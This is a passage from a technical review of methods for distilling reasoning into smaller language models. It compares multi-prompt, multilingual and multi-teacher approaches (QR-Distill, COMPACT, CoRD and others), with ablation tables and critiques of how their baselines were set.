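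An answer check and a judge model then filter the traces. Two students, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, train at the same time. A small network called the router takes an encoding of each remaining trace and selects which students train on it. An added loss term penalizes sending every trace to both students or to neither. Peer teaching pulls each student's internal representation of a trace towards a weighted average of both students' representations.

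Over five benchmarks, QR-Distill averaged 59.2% with Mistral and 59.9% with Gemma, compared with 48.9% and 50.4% for one trace per question. Adding more teacher answers gave 50.4% and 51.4%, while adding backward reasoning gave 56.8% and 54.6%. Adding a new kind of reasoning therefore seems to help more than adding traces of the usual kind, although the paper took its baseline scores from earlier work, which may have used different training.

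The ablation removes one component at a time. ARC is a set of science questions, and ANLI asks whether one statement follows from another.

| Student | Version | ARC | ANLI | Date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Full method | 80.3 | 55.8 | 73.4 | 69.8 |
| Mistral | No filter | 78.0 | 53.0 | 66.9 | 66.0 |
| Mistral | No router | 78.1 | 59.0 | 72.8 | 70.0 |
| Mistral | No peer teaching | 75.4 | 59.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 |
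| Gemma | Full method | 78.1 | 51.5 | 79.3 | 69.6 |
| Gemma | No filter | 68.0 | 31.1 | 69.2 | 56.1 |
| Gemma | No router | 75.2 | 30.2 | 78.1 | 61.2 |
| Gemma | No peer teaching | 77.9 | 46.3 | 76.3 | 66.9 |

The filter helped on every benchmark for both students. The router made no difference to Mistral's average score, and most of its 8.5-point benefit for Gemma comes from ANLI. Without the router, Gemma scored 30.2% on ANLI, below both the 33% expected from guessing among three labels and the 37.9% it scored before training. That looks like a failed training run, so the router's usual benefit is probably much smaller. Peer teaching added 0.9 points for Mistral and 2.8 for Gemma.

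The ablation keeps all six prompts throughout, so measuring what they add would require training students on six filtered traces from a single prompt.

Changing the language of the reasoning also produces variety. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) made reasoning models think in one of 15 languages by inserting a translated opening phrase, then answer in English. It sampled 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and measured the share that were functionally distinct. At T = 0.6, Qwen3-8B scored 28.6% when it thought in English, 41.3% in Hebrew and 43.7% with a different language for each sample. Using a different language for each sample therefore gave about 6.6 distinct answers out of 15, compared with 4.3 for English alone.

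Mixing languages at T = 1.0 gave about as much diversity as English at T = 2.0. At T = 0.6, quality was slightly lower with other languages than with English. A model that graded the answers from 0 to 100 gave English thinking 96.8 and the other languages 95.8 on average. However, Xu and Zhang did not train a student, and their questions have no right answers. They compared final answers, so the study can't show whether a model that thinks in Hebrew solves an algebra problem by another path, or whether a student would learn from the difference.

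### More paths or more teachers

Using several teachers can help because their traces follow different paths, because one teacher is better than the rest, or because there are more traces. Pooling samples from several self-trained LLaMA models did not show which of these reasons applied.

The SSFT experiments partly separate these explanations. The strongest source, gpt-oss-120b at high effort, answered about 79% of the 1,000 training questions correctly, while the whole pool averaged 67.5%. Ordinary SFT on four mixed traces per question still beat SFT on one gpt-oss trace by 0.4 points on AIME 2024 and 3.2 on AIME 2025, but it did worse on MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench, even with four times as many traces. Adding teachers therefore helped little on its own.

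A second experiment used only one teacher, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote four traces for each of 1,000 programming questions. Three students trained on these traces and then with GFPO. On LiveCodeBench, SSFT scored 52.1%, ordinary SFT 47.1% and random matching 45.4%. Because all three students had the same traces, SSFT's five-point lead over ordinary SFT must come from how it uses them.

Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts*, used four teachers with 32 to 72 billion parameters, each of which writes a trace for every question. Their method, COMPACT, weights each trace's loss by three scores that it computes from the student:

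- Consensus is higher when the student represents the trace much like the other teachers' traces.
- Adaptability is higher when the student's probability for the right answer jumps at words such as "therefore".
- Difficulty is the student's average loss per token on the trace, and it lowers the weight.

A softmax turns the combined scores into weights for the four traces.

COMPACT raised Qwen2.5-7B from 77.2% to 82.7% on MATH-500 and from 30.3% to 46.4% on GPQA Diamond, where the best competing method reached 37.9%. But with the 1.5-billion-parameter student, another multi-teacher method scored 58.1% on MATH-500, against 56.2% for COMPACT. The other methods used their original training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more teachers.

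In the ablation of the weights, averaging the four teachers equally improved on the untrained student but did worse than the full method. Removing adaptability lowered scores on tasks outside mathematics by a relative 9.7%, removing difficulty by 8.6% and removing consensus by 5.5%. The paper doesn't report accuracy for the same method with a single teacher. Consensus also works against variety, because it gives less weight to correct but unusual methods as well as to invented arguments. COMPACT may gain more from choosing among its teachers than from the differences between their paths.

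*Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) reports gains of 14 to 18% on AIME 2024 from using two teachers instead of either one alone. But in the single-teacher versions, teachers also didn't give feedback on each other's work or have their steps stitched together, so the gain can't be credited to the second teacher alone.

Yun, Shin and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest comparison in *Distilling Long-CoT Reasoning through Collaborative Stepwise Multi-Teacher Decoding*. Their method, CoRD, has three teachers write one trace together. Each teacher proposes a next step for each of four partial traces, and CoRD keeps the best four of the 12 results. It scores each result by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a separate model, QwQ-32B, gives to the known answer after the steps so far. MoRSD uses a similar measure to choose among whole traces.

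The baseline has each teacher write four complete traces and keeps the highest-scoring one. Both methods ran once with each of two teacher setups. One used QwQ-32B as all three teachers, at temperatures of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The other used QwQ-32B, R1-Qwen-32B (a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, all at 0.6. The students were three sizes of R1-Qwen, trained on 817 questions. Each cell gives the AIME 2024 result, then the AIME 2025 result.

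| Training traces | 7B student | 14B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 / 37.5 | 68.1 / 50.6 | 71.6 / 53.8 |
| Best whole trace, one kind of teacher | 55.8 / 40.2 | 72.5 / 54.7 | 74.2 / 62.7 |
| Best whole trace, three kinds | 56.6 / 42.1 | 68.1 / 54.6 | 75.0 / 62.1 |
| CoRD, one kind of teacher | 58.5 / 42.9 | 73.7 / 59.3 | 75.8 / 64.4 |
| CoRD, three kinds | 60.8 / 45.6 | 74.8 / 62.3 | 79.6 / 70.2 |

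Under CoRD, where teachers can build on one another's steps, replacing copies of one teacher with three different teachers added 3.1 points on average and helped in all six comparisons. With whole traces, the same change lost 0.3 points.

Yun and colleagues conclude that teachers of the same kind offer limited diversity even at different temperatures. Their evidence is indirect, because they infer diversity from the quality of the traces instead of measuring how much the traces differ. They also tested only a narrow range of low temperatures, at which teachers rarely sample unlikely tokens, so the experiment doesn't show what one teacher at T = 1.0 would contribute.

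With all three teachers, CoRD produced a 32-billion-parameter student that outscored each of its teachers and beat the students CoRD produced from any one teacher. A stronger teacher doesn't explain the gain, because Phi-4-reasoning-plus scores only about a point higher than QwQ-32B on each contest and R1-Qwen-32B scores well below both. CoRD with copies of Phi-4-reasoning-plus alone gave a student that scored 72.5% and 63.9%, and with R1-Qwen-32B alone the student scored 69.8% and 56.0%. Both did worse than CoRD with QwQ-32B alone. More sampling doesn't explain the gain either. Doubling the number of whole traces to choose from gave 74.6% and 63.8%, and took slightly more computing time than CoRD.

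The scoring model matters at least as much as the mix of teachers. With R1-Qwen-32B as the scorer and the same three teachers, the student scored 68.5% on AIME 2024 and 53.2% on AIME 2025, slightly worse than before training.
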